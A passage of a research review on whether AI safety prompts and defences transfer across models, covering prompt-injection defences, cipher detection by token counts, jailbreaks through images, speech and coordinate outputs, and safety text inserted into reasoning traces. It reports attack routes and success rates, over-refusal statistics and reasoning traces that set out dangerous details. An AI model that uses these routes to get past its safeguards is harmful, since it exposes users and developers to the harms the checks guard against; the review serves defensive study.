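Hong, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *DP-OPT* that a prompt can work across models only if it does not depend on one model's tokenisation or internal vectors. Their evidence comes from classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They cite an earlier experiment in which machine-optimised strings lost 10.9 and 15.7 percentage points of accuracy when researchers moved them from GPT-2 to two versions of the OPT model. In their own test, moving such a string from Vicuna-7b to an OpenAI model lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. The strings were barely readable,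 with fragments such as "immatureollywood".

Vicuna-7b also wrote fluent instructions for four classification tasks, which were then tested on two other models. Accuracy rose in seven of the eight cases and fell by 0.1 points in the other. Some of the gain must come from the new models being more capable than Vicuna-7b, so it doesn't measure transfer alone. But the optimised string lost accuracy when it was moved from Vicuna-7b to one of these same stronger models, so the difference between fluent and optimised prompts is probably real.

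Optimised strings sometimes work on a new model. The suffix that Zhou and colleagues found by searching on Llama-2-7B also stopped most automated attacks on GPT-4, although the two models have different tokenisers. It is unclear why it worked there. A developer can try such a string on a new model, but has less reason to expect it to work than they would with a readable rule.

### Trained vectors and DefensiveTokens

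Defences made of trained vectors are the most closely tied to a single model. A model uses the tokeniser's output to look up vectors in its embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in its vocabulary, but a trained vector bypasses that lookup.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, add five such vectors in front of the input. They start with random numbers and leave the model's own weights unchanged. In half of the training examples, the data that the model has to process contains a hidden instruction. Training adjusts the vectors to minimise

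−log p(y | t, x)

where t stands for the vectors, x for the input and y for the answer the undefended model gave before anyone inserted the hidden instruction. The model thus learns to carry on as if the injection weren't there. On inputs without an injection, the same loss keeps its answers close to what they were.

The researchers compared DefensiveTokens with two written defences. One is a reminder to ignore any instructions in the data, and the other repeats the user's task after the data. The table shows attack success rates on TaskTracker, a benchmark with 31,000 examples of prompt injection.

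| Model | No defence | Written reminder | Task repeated | DefensiveTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 16.4% | 19.8% | 5.5% | 0.27% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 26.6% | 23.3% | 11.1% | 0.19% |
| Falcon3-7B | 27.7% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 0.27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 18.5% | 0.25% |

The written reminder made two of the four models more vulnerable. Repeating the task helped all four, but attacks still succeeded 11% of the time on average, compared with 0.24% for DefensiveTokens. The vectors had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers, but an adaptive attack that took their exact values into account still succeeded 48.8% of the time on average, down from 95.2% without a defence. These results all concern prompt injection, and Chen and colleagues state that the method does not protect against jailbreaks.

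Each model needs its own vectors. Those for Llama3.1-8B each contain 4,096 numbers to match the length of the model's token vectors, so a model that uses another length could not accept them. Matching lengths may not be enough, because training chose the values for their effect on one particular set of weights. Chen and colleagues made a separate set for each of their four models and did not test any set on another model.

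A developer also cannot translate the vectors into words and carry those over. The absolute values of the numbers in each vector add up to 4,332 on average, compared with 34 for the vectors of Llama3.1-8B's ordinary tokens. No text comes close to having the same effect. The improvement from Zheng, Yin and colleagues' trained vectors also disappeared when the vectors were converted into text.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives another indication that words have a meaning for a model that trained vectors may lack. The researchers put either an English label for reckless behaviour or a specially trained token in the system prompt of models that they had not yet fine-tuned. The label made a reckless answer at least 50 times more likely relative to its alternative. The trained token made it only about two to five times more likely on Qwen and had no effect on Gemma. (A third model,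 OLMo, reacted about equally to any one-word prompt.)

Making DefensiveTokens requires access to the model's weights, so only the provider can do it for a proprietary model. Training takes only about an hour on four A100 chips for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the provider can't assume the same recipe will work on a new model. On Llama3.1-8B, a single vector reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 69% to under 1%. On Falcon3-7B, a single vector left the rate at 70%, and it took five to bring it below 5%.

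The best position for the vectors also varies. DefensiveTokens work at the start of the input, but placing them at the end ruined Llama3.1-8B's ordinary answers. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that SafeToken, a trained vector for reasoning models, worked much better where the model begins its output than at the front of the prompt.

### Detecting disguised text by counting tokens

Some guardrails use the tokeniser itself as a detector. People sometimes disguise harmful requests with simple ciphers or encodings, which a capable model may still be able to read. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, detect such text by calculating

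characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens

BPE gives long tokens only to strings that occur often in its training text. Disguised text contains few of these, so the tokeniser splits it into short pieces. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the researchers' example passage of 613 characters takes up 128 tokens in plain English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 tokens in a cipher that replaces each letter with another (2.1 characters per token). The filter blocks anything below 2.92 characters per token, so it would block only the disguised version.

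Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each. It sorted them correctly at least 99.7% of the time with each of four tokenisers. The researchers appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, so results on new text could be somewhat worse. Chinese and Arabic caused problems because ordinary text in those languages also breaks into many tokens, so they ran a second tokeniser first to recognise such languages.

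The paper calls the method "model-agnostic", and it works with any BPE tokeniser, but the threshold does not carry over. The best value ranged from 2.69 characters per token for Qwen 3 to 2.92 for GPT-4o. A change like Anthropic's could shift the best threshold much further. Suppose English text averages 4.0 characters per token and the filter blocks anything below 2.9. If a new tokeniser produces 1.42 times as many tokens, the average falls to 2.8, and the filter starts to block ordinary English. The developer would have to find a new threshold or keep the old tokeniser running for the filter.

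The signal disappears in a model that reads single bytes. Each unaccented English letter is one byte and therefore one token, so the plain passage of 613 characters and its disguised version would both have about 613 tokens, or one character per token. No threshold on that ratio could distinguish them. A developer could still run a separate BPE tokeniser as a filter, but this would be an extra step on top of the model's normal processing.

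Some byte models group bytes into patches. Fixed-length patches would not restore the signal, because every text would have the same number of bytes per patch. If a model instead learns where to put the boundaries, disguised text might break into shorter patches than ordinary text, and a similar filter could then work. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### How close byte-level models are

Reading bytes would also remove the problem of non-canonical tokenisations. If the vocabulary consists only of the 256 possible bytes, there is only one way to split any string of bytes. A safety-trained byte model would therefore never receive a familiar request split in an unfamiliar way, although it could still receive unfamiliar spellings and encodings.

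For now, byte-level models are mostly a research subject. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still used word pieces. At least one recent major model, GPT-6.1, still does, as its vocabulary of about 200,000 entries shows. The main obstacle to byte-level models is the extra computation they need, since a text has roughly four times as many bytes as tokens.

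In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 200 million to three billion parameters. The byte models predicted text better than conventional models with the same number of parameters, but worse than those trained with the same amount of computation. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained two models of about 350 million parameters on the same text in the same order, one with BPE and one with four-byte patches. The BPE model predicted text 4.9% to 9.3% better, depending on the type of text, but the byte model scored higher on a test of manipulating characters, with 53.7% against 40.0%.

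If someone trained both models in a pair like this to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests in the same way, they could isolate the tokeniser's effect on a safety prompt. Maliyawala and Lisal's comparison did not cover safety.

Plain wording may work in byte models too. When Wang and colleagues had a byte model copy a string of English words with the spaces removed, its middle layers concentrated attention on a few positions near the ends of words. The model had evidently learned to group letters into word-like units without a tokeniser. If later layers work with such units, a written rule could reach them in much the same form as in a conventional model.

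A provider that wanted to switch could also do so quickly. Converting Olmo 3 took less than 1% of a typical training budget, and the converted model came close to the original on most tests. A developer's safety prompt would still be readable after such a switch, but a filter based on characters per token would stop working immediately.

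## What happens when requests arrive as images or sound

A replacement model may accept images and speech where the old one accepted only text. Users can then send requests that never pass through the text tokeniser, while the safety prompt is still text. The prompt works on these requests only if the model connects the prompt's rules with the content of the image or recording.

### How pictures and sound reach the model

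Many models that accept pictures or sound began as text models. Their makers add an encoder, a separate network that converts a picture or recording into vectors. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) says the usual design combines features from text, images and sound in a shared vector space, where a photo of a dog ideally ends up close to the word "dog". The model receives the encoder's vectors in the same sequence as the text tokens, and attention combines information from all of them.

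*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs for audio. Some models pass the encoder's vectors on directly. Others convert the recording into a series of sound tokens from a fixed list, much as a tokeniser does with text. GLM-4-Voice, for example, uses one token for every 0.08 seconds of sound.

Suppose the customer-service assistant has a rule to refuse if a user asks how to get into another customer's account. A typed question about this would closely match the rule. But a user could instead upload a screenshot of another customer's login page and type "How do I get past this?", which doesn't mention an account. The assistant can apply the rule only if the encoder captures what the page shows and the model combines that with the question.

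Peng and colleagues gave 12 audio models the same 246 harmful requests as text and as speech. On average, the models complied with 17.0% of the typed requests and 21.5% of the spoken ones, but the gap varied widely between models. LLaMA-Omni complied with 9.6% of typed requests and 58.9% of spoken ones, while the rates were nearly equal for Qwen2-Audio (6.9% typed, 7.3% spoken) and GLM-4-Voice (18.7% typed, 19.5% spoken).

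The researchers also plotted the last-layer hidden states of these three models. LLaMA-Omni's harmful and harmless requests were well separated when typed but formed a single cluster when spoken. Peng and colleagues conclude that sound tokens are the more promising design. But Qwen2-Audio passes on continuous vectors, as LLaMA-Omni does, and has no such gap, so training probably matters at least as much.

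### The same request in different forms

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, tested whether models still respond safely when a request changes form but keeps its meaning. By their standard, a model that responds safely to one version of a request should respond safely to every version with the same meaning. Failures to meet this standard are mostly cases of mismatched generalisation, but holding the meaning constant makes them easier to measure.

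The researchers wrote 500 harmful instructions and tested six models on 13 versions of each, as typed text or pictures of text, in English, Welsh and Tamil. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request, and any score above 0 counted as a successful attack. The table gives success rates for the plainest English versions.

| Model | Typed text | One picture | Several pictures |
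|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash was among the safest models with typed text but by far the least safe with a single picture. GPT-4o mini was safer with pictures than with text. Almost no requests succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet as typed text or single pictures, but a quarter succeeded when they were spread over several pictures, which a developer who tested only the first two formats would have missed.

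Some of the low rates are less reassuring than they look. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused 69% of harmless requests in unusual visual forms, so it may sometimes have refused because of the form alone. The models correctly understood only about 3% of the Welsh and Tamil requests sent as pictures, compared with 45% of those sent as text. A model is unlikely to give a harmful answer to a request it cannot read, but a more capable successor may be able to read it.

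A separate experiment on eight models from the GPT, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families compared harmful requests made in one message with the same requests spread over several. The average success rates were close, at 21.0% and 24.1%, but the requests that succeeded often differed between the two forms. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% only in one.

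These models are several generations old. The experiments tested the models' own safety training, so they do not show how much a safety prompt would have helped. However, the results show that testing a model with typed requests cannot replace testing it with pictures.

### Rewriting requests in plain English

Models usually refuse most reliably when a request is in plain English text, so Broomfield and colleagues built a guardrail that converts other requests into that form. The model first rewrites the message and its pictures as a plain English instruction, without answering it, and then responds to that instruction. If it refuses, the user receives the refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original message.

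The researchers tested this on GPT-4o with the two types of image attack that had worked best against it. The guardrail lowered the attack success rate from 44% to 6% and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used Nvidia toolkit, lowered the attack success rate to 7% but refused 42% of harmless requests.

This approach could help a safety prompt carry over, because a developer would need to write and test the rules mainly for plain English. However, the model has to produce three outputs for a harmless request instead of one. The approach also fails if the plain version loses the harmful intent, because the check then finds nothing wrong and the model answers the original message, in the form where its safety training is weaker. Broomfield and colleagues therefore recommend a rewriting model at least as capable as the one it protects.

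The tests used pictures of text. For the login screenshot, the rewriting model would have to describe a scene and work out what the user wants from it, which is harder than transcribing text.

### A classifier inside the model

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, leave the request as it is and look for a layer of the model where different forms of the same content already have similar vectors. They compare pairs that match, such as a picture and its caption or a recording and its transcript, with pairs that do not. For each layer, they calculate

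U-Score = average similarity of matching pairs − average similarity of mismatched pairs

where similarity is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. A high score means that the layer represents content in much the same way whatever its form. For pictures, the best layer was number 22 of 28 in Molmo-7B. For speech, it was number 21 of 32 in LLaMA-Omni.

OmniGuard then trains a small neural network to classify requests as harmful or harmless from the vectors at that layer, without changing the model itself. The image version needed about 3,500 training examples, and the speech version learned from English text that the researchers had converted to speech.

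Verma and colleagues report that OmniGuard's accuracy averaged 88.31% on 11 image benchmarks, 20.44 points above the strongest competitor, VLMGuard. VLMGuard did well on pictures with a separate question but poorly on pictures of disguised text. OmniGuard led the best competitor on each of these two groups of benchmarks by only about 5 to 7 points. OmniGuard also missed nearly all requests that came as pictures of encoded text. Its accuracy on speech was 93.09%, but the researchers knew of no other speech detector to compare it with.

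The image benchmarks appear to contain only harmful requests, so these accuracies are detection rates and do not measure how many harmless pictures OmniGuard would block. That number could be large, since the image version was trained on almost six times as many harmful examples as harmless ones.

The speech result comes from LLaMA-Omni, the model that complied with most spoken harmful requests in Peng and colleagues' tests. A classifier could evidently find signs of harm in its middle layers, even though they did not lead the model to refuse. The two studies used different requests, but together they suggest that the model has less trouble recognising harmful speech than refusing it. A safety prompt that makes refusal more likely might help in such a case.

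OmniGuard adds very little computation because it reuses vectors that the model calculates anyway. On one set of harmful requests, it took 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest separate guard model. It needs access to the model's hidden states, so a developer who rents a proprietary model cannot use it. The method can be applied to a new model, but someone would have to find the best layer and train the classifier again.

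### Safety prompts for images

A much simpler remedy is to write a rule that mentions pictures. AdaShield, introduced in 2024, does this with a "shield prompt". According to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), the prompt tells the model to inspect both the picture and the instruction, refuse with a standard reply if either is harmful, and otherwise answer normally.

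AdaShield also has an adaptive version, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt using a small set of malicious requests. This produces a pool of prompts for different situations, and AdaShield picks the one that best suits each incoming request. According to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), it can also leave the prompt out if the request does not resemble any of the malicious ones, so that the model is less likely to refuse harmless requests.

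*MMJ-Bench* (2024) tested both versions on six image models. On one set of picture-based attacks, the fixed prompt lowered the average success rate from 22.2% to 3.5%, and the adaptive version lowered it to 2.0%. The fixed prompt helped on every model, but the success rate fell from 34.5% to 0.5% on LLaVA-1.6 and only from 12.5% to 6.5% on the smaller MiniGPT-4.

More recent models also respond to written safety rules when a request includes a picture, even if the rules do not mention pictures. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, used a two-sentence prompt that tells the model to be harmless and not to help with requests that have a dangerous or unethical intent. They paired innocent pictures with questions that made the combination harmful. With the prompt, the share of these questions refused rose from 56.8% to 69.7% for Gemini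 3.5 Flash, from 78.0% to 91.2% for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 93.6% to 96.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The rule therefore carried over from text to pictures, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On a separate set of requests that look risky but are harmless, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate rose from 15.3% to 27.7%. The rate for VisionReasoner-7B, another open model, rose only from 2.3% to 5.3%.

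### Safety prompts for speech

Peng and colleagues took three safety prompts from work on image models, including AdaShield's, and adapted them to their 12 audio models. All three helped, and AdaShield's helped most, lowering the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 34.1%. It cut compliance with plain spoken requests from 21.5% to 9.4%, but the strongest attack still succeeded 75.9% of the time, down from 96.2%. It also lowered the models' accuracy on spoken general-knowledge questions by 6.3%.

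A plain text rule did much better in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned three audio models on harmless data, which weakened their safety, then added a short system prompt telling the models to refuse illegal, harmful, unethical or dangerous requests. Kimi-Audio's compliance with one set of harmful requests fell from 65.6% to zero, and the other two models ended below 1%. On a second set, all three ended below 6%. Although the prompt did not mention sound, the models evidently still connected the rule with the requests and needed only a stronger instruction to refuse.

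Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, also measured the drawbacks of such a prompt. They tested ten open audio models with spoken versions of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Their prompt told the model to refuse requests for harmful practical guidance but answer harmless requests normally, including educational or historical ones about sensitive topics. The table gives the results for five of the models and the average for all ten. Attack success is averaged over plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack.

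| Model | Attack success, no prompt | Attack success, with prompt | Harmless refused, no prompt | Harmless refused, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 26.0% | 1.0% | 6% | 53% |
| MiDashengLM-7B | 32.0% | 10.7% | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 13.7% | 3.7% | 25% | 40% |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 5.3% | 4.3% | 56% | 75% |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 54.0% | 17.2% | 1% | 51% |
| Average of all ten | 24.5% | 6.4% | 17.1% | 46.1% |

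The prompt eliminated about three quarters of the successful attacks, but the models then refused almost half of the harmless requests, which would be unacceptable for most products. The trade-off was much better on MiDashengLM, where the prompt eliminated two thirds of the successful attacks and over-refusal rose by nine points. On MOSS-Audio-4B, the prompt made the model refuse many more harmless requests and hardly improved its safety. Even where the average improved, individual attacks could become more successful. The success rate of one kind of attack rose from 39% to 50% on Voxtral-Small.

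It is unclear how much of this over-refusal comes from the sound, because Feng and colleagues did not give the models the same requests as text, and safety prompts also increase over-refusal in text models. But the explicit instruction to answer harmless requests did not prevent over-refusal, so a developer should measure it on spoken requests instead of relying on such an instruction.

Some models have no place for a system prompt. The chat template of the two Voxtral models has no system role, so Feng and colleagues put the safety prompt in the user's message. Shayegani and colleagues left the image model Molmo2 out of their prompt tests for the same reason. When a developer moves to such a model, its safety rules lose whatever priority the old model gave to system instructions.

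### When the answer is not text

Models also increasingly answer in forms other than text. A model asked to find something in a picture can return the coordinates of a point or a box. Software can then click on that spot, or a robot can move towards it, without a person reading the answer first.

Shayegani and colleagues compared answers to 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair had the same picture and intent, but one asked for text and the other asked for a location, given as a point or box. All five models refused less often when asked for a location. The table shows refusal rates with and without the two-sentence prompt for 164 requests about robot safety, such as choosing an object that would injure someone.

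| Model | Text, no prompt | Text, with prompt | Location, no prompt | Location, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% | 89.6% | 39.6% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.4% | 58.5% | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.7% | 97.0% | 4.9% | 8.5% |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 20.1% | 57.3% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

The prompt made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse nearly everything it should when the model answered in text, but had almost no effect when it answered with locations. A developer who had tested only the text answers would have greatly overestimated how well the prompt worked.

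One possible reason is that a request for coordinates leaves the model no natural way to refuse. The researchers tried a longer prompt that let the model refuse by returning dummy coordinates. This helped in some cases, but Qwen3-VL-8B still refused only 11.0% of the robot-safety requests that asked for a location. When that model answered in text, the longer prompt also raised its refusal rate on one set of harmless requests from zero to 43.7%.

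The models' training seems to be the main cause. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse only in text, it became even less likely to refuse requests for locations. When they trained it to refuse requests for locations, it refused more often in both forms. The hidden states also fit this explanation. At the last input token, harmful requests for a location were closer to harmless requests than the matching requests for text were. A safety prompt therefore has to shift the model's hidden state further to produce a refusal.

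VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers. On requests that prompted it to pick out a person by stereotype, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, but the model returned a location in over 99% of cases.

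## What happens when models reason before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A safety prompt can affect their answers directly or through the reasoning, so a prompt that works on models that answer immediately may work differently on these.

### From one stage to two

A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, a text for its own use in which it works through the request, and then writes its answer. Markers in the chat template separate the two. The answer depends on the trace as well as the prompt. If x is the prompt, r the trace and y the answer, then

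p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes this trace after this prompt, and the second is the probability that it then gives this answer. A safety rule is part of the prompt x, so it can affect both. The rule can lead the model to discuss it in the trace, and attention can also carry information from the rule directly to the answer.

The second factor also shows how a rule might lose influence. Suppose the customer-service assistant has 200 tokens of safety rules and a user sends a 50-token request. If the model answers at once, the rules make up 80% of the text before the answer. If it first writes a 3,000-token trace, they make up only 6%. The rules can still have a large influence, because attention can pick out a few important tokens from a long text. But if the trace never mentions them and treats the request as an ordinary problem,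 the answer comes after 3,000 tokens that all favour helping.

### Putting the rule into the trace

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tests a direct remedy, which is to insert a sentence into the model's reasoning trace, usually at the start. The model then continues as if it had written the sentence itself. The method, called Thinking Intervention, needs no training and almost no extra computation. The paper tests it on QwQ-32B and on five Qwen and Llama models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1. All six models date from early 2025 and are now old.

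One test measured robustness as the share of hidden instructions that the models ignored. Each of its 500 examples contained a task, some data and an unrelated instruction hidden in the data, such as a question about what books are made of in the middle of a legal text. The prompt included a reminder to follow only the instructions in the task section, and the sentence inserted into the trace was a similar reminder in the first person.

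| Model | No addition | Reminder in prompt | Sentence in trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 44.8% | 48.0% | 53.8% | 57.0% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 34.2% | 50.4% | 52.8% | 65.8% |

The same written reminder raised robustness by 0 points on R1-Qwen-7B, 4.4 on the 14B model, 11.4 on the 32B model and 14.0 on QwQ-32B. Combining it with the inserted sentence nearly doubled R1-Qwen-32B's robustness, and the quality of the models' work on the main task hardly changed. However, a sentence in the trace was not always better than one in the prompt. The two did equally well on R1-Qwen-14B, and the reminder did better on QwQ-32B. (The high starting score of R1-Qwen-7B is probably no credit to it. The researchers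 suggest that it often failed to carry out the hidden instruction because it was less capable.)

The researchers measured refusals with XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Without safety text, the three R1-Qwen models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Starting the reasoning trace with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised refusals of harmful requests by more than 40 points. It lowered compliance with harmless requests by less than two points on the two larger models, and by more on the smallest. On R1-Qwen-32B, a longer sentence that also told the model to check how dangerous the request was raised refusals by another ten points or so, but lowered compliance by more than ten points.

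Inserted sentences also strengthened written safety prompts. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful requests, R1-Qwen-32B refused about 87% when it had both Llama 2's official safety prompt and the inserted sentence, nearly 20 points more than with the prompt alone. But a version of the model already fine-tuned for safety gained at most 1.8 points on the same test. The large gains came from models with very weak safety training, so they are weak evidence of what the method would add to a well-trained model.

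To explain the effect, the researchers examined attention in the last layer of R1-Qwen-14B for one harmful question about a weapon. When the prompt included "You are a safe assistant", the later tokens of the trace gave that sentence little attention, and the model answered the question. When the trace began with "I am a safe assistant", that sentence received much more attention, and the model refused. This fits the idea that the prompt gets less attention as the trace grows, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a single example, and the trace that ended in a refusal was only three sentences long, so there was far less other text to draw attention away from the inserted sentence.

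Most providers of proprietary models do not let developers edit the trace, so Thinking Intervention is mainly an option for open models.

### How much a trace changes the decision

The inserted sentence worked best at the start of the trace. Placing it in the middle or at the end instead reduced refusals on SORRY-Bench by 10 to 20 points. The researchers suspect that a model becomes harder to redirect once it has reasoned in one direction for a while.

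Later work supports this. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four newer open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning trace to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its balanced accuracy, which gives refusals and compliant answers equal weight, was between 76% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than guessing.

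Ri and colleagues also cut traces short at various points and had the model write eight answers from each. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then

4q(1 − q)

measures how open the outcome still is. It equals 1 when half the answers refuse and 0 when all eight agree. After only a fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 for every model. The text of the traces can hide this. Between 15% and 34% of them switched at some point between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but most of these switches had no significant effect on the answer.

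A predictable decision can still be a good one, since many requests are clearly harmful or clearly harmless from the start. The trace does matter, since turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for up to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. But if the model mostly decides near the start, a long trace has less chance to undo a safety prompt than the token counts suggest, because the model has read the whole prompt before the trace begins. This last point is an inference, because Ri and colleagues did not vary the system prompt.

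Deciding early is a problem when the harm becomes apparent only through reasoning. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models responded safely in 100% of cases on average when a short input stated the harmful request outright, but in only 52% to 60% when they had to infer it from scattered pieces of information. Models without a reasoning stage had a similar gap, so reasoning neither caused the gap nor closed it. A rule against harmful requests probably helps less in such cases, because there is little for it to apply to at the start.

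Ri and colleagues also tested three methods of adding safety text to the trace. The table shows the results for SafePath, which puts a short safety statement at the start, much as Thinking Intervention does.

| Model | Harmful answered, before | Harmful answered, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 68.2% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 30.7% | 21.2% | 49.1% |
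| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 22.5% | 44.9% | 48.8% |

Over-refusal rose much more here than in the Thinking Intervention experiments. On Phi-4-Reasoning, it rose by 33 points, while compliance with harmful requests fell by only 15. Part of the difference must come from the tests, since Ri and colleagues deliberately chose difficult harmful requests. Still, the results resemble those for ordinary safety prompts, which mostly make a model more likely to refuse in general. Moving the safety text from the prompt into the reasoning trace does not seem to change that.

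### Whether reasoning makes models less safe

Switching to a reasoning model can change how safely a system answers, even before the developer adds a prompt. This effect can be isolated by testing the same model with reasoning on and off, but not by comparing different models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on four sizes of Qwen3. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests from 47.1% to 52.8% on the smallest model, from 31.7% to 40.8% on the next smallest, from 16.4% to 18.9% on the 4B model and from 18.3% to 20.0% on the 8B model, though the last increase was not statistically significant.

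In Ri and colleagues' tests, reasoning made three of the four models more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B less likely to comply with either. No model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues found a marked case of the same trade-off when they tested five reasoning models in their work on instruction priority. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from refusing too much to refusing too little when it reasoned. Without reasoning, it answered only 3.3% of adversarial harmful requests but also only 60.8% of harmless ones. With reasoning, it answered 29.65% and 97.6%. If every request it did not answer counts as a refusal, d′, which measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, rises only from 2.11 to 2.51. The model's readiness to refuse changes far more, with c, which is higher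 when a model is less ready to refuse, rising from −0.78 to 0.72.

This may also explain an odd earlier result. The safety rules that Zheng and colleagues took from earlier work raised this model's attack success rate by almost eight points when it reasoned. The rules end with a statement that the model is "first and foremost" a helpful assistant, and a model that reasons about its instructions could be strongly influenced by that statement. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a developer could easily test it by deleting the statement.

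A model's reasoning trace can also be harmful. *Chain of Risk* describes cases in which a model sets out dangerous details in its trace and then refuses in its answer, and others in which the trace looks fairly harmless but the answer is harmful. When Latif and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either part was, switching reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe responses by 5.2 to 13.4 points. A developer whose users can read the trace therefore needs to test both parts.

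These measurements come from fairly small open models. The three commercial models that Latif and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers to only 2.5% to 5.5% of harmful requests, which leaves much less room for reasoning or a safety prompt to make a difference on such tests.

### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

Reasoning could also make written rules more effective. A model that answers at once has no opportunity to compare the request with each rule, whereas a reasoning model can recall the relevant one and work out whether it applies. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method built on this idea, which the company used for its early reasoning models:

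1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant part of its written safety policy into the system prompt and has the model respond to a range of requests. The resulting traces discuss the policy.
3. It deletes the policy from the system prompts and trains the model on the requests, traces and answers that remain. The model thus learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
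4. It trains the model further by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that can read the policy.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to avoid being tracked by the police. The model decodes the message in its reasoning, applies the policy against helping people break the law, and refuses. This may address mismatched generalisation, since the model turns an unusually written request into plain text before responding. OpenAI reported that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests.

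There are also practical reasons to delete the policy. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), a complete policy makes the input long and slow to process, and the model may overlook some of its instructions. When a provider moves to a new model, it can reuse the policy text to produce training data, but it has to repeat the training. A developer who rents the model cannot see or edit the learned policy.

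Pathmanathan and Huang applied the method to six small models, training them on traces from larger reasoning models. A more capable teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The training also only partly replaced the students' earlier unsafe behaviour. When a student gave a harmful answer, repeating the request often produced mostly safe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three tests by choosing, from eight answers, the one whose hidden state least resembled the original model's.

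Similar training can have opposite effects on different models. Ri and colleagues tested STAR-1, which fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 41.0%, but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 45.5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, it raised compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 71.7% and lowered over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8%. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety, and the new examples may have displaced some of that training.

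*Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed on several families of open models that reasoning-based safeguards also depend on the template that separates the reasoning from the answer.

### Reasoning about which instruction comes first

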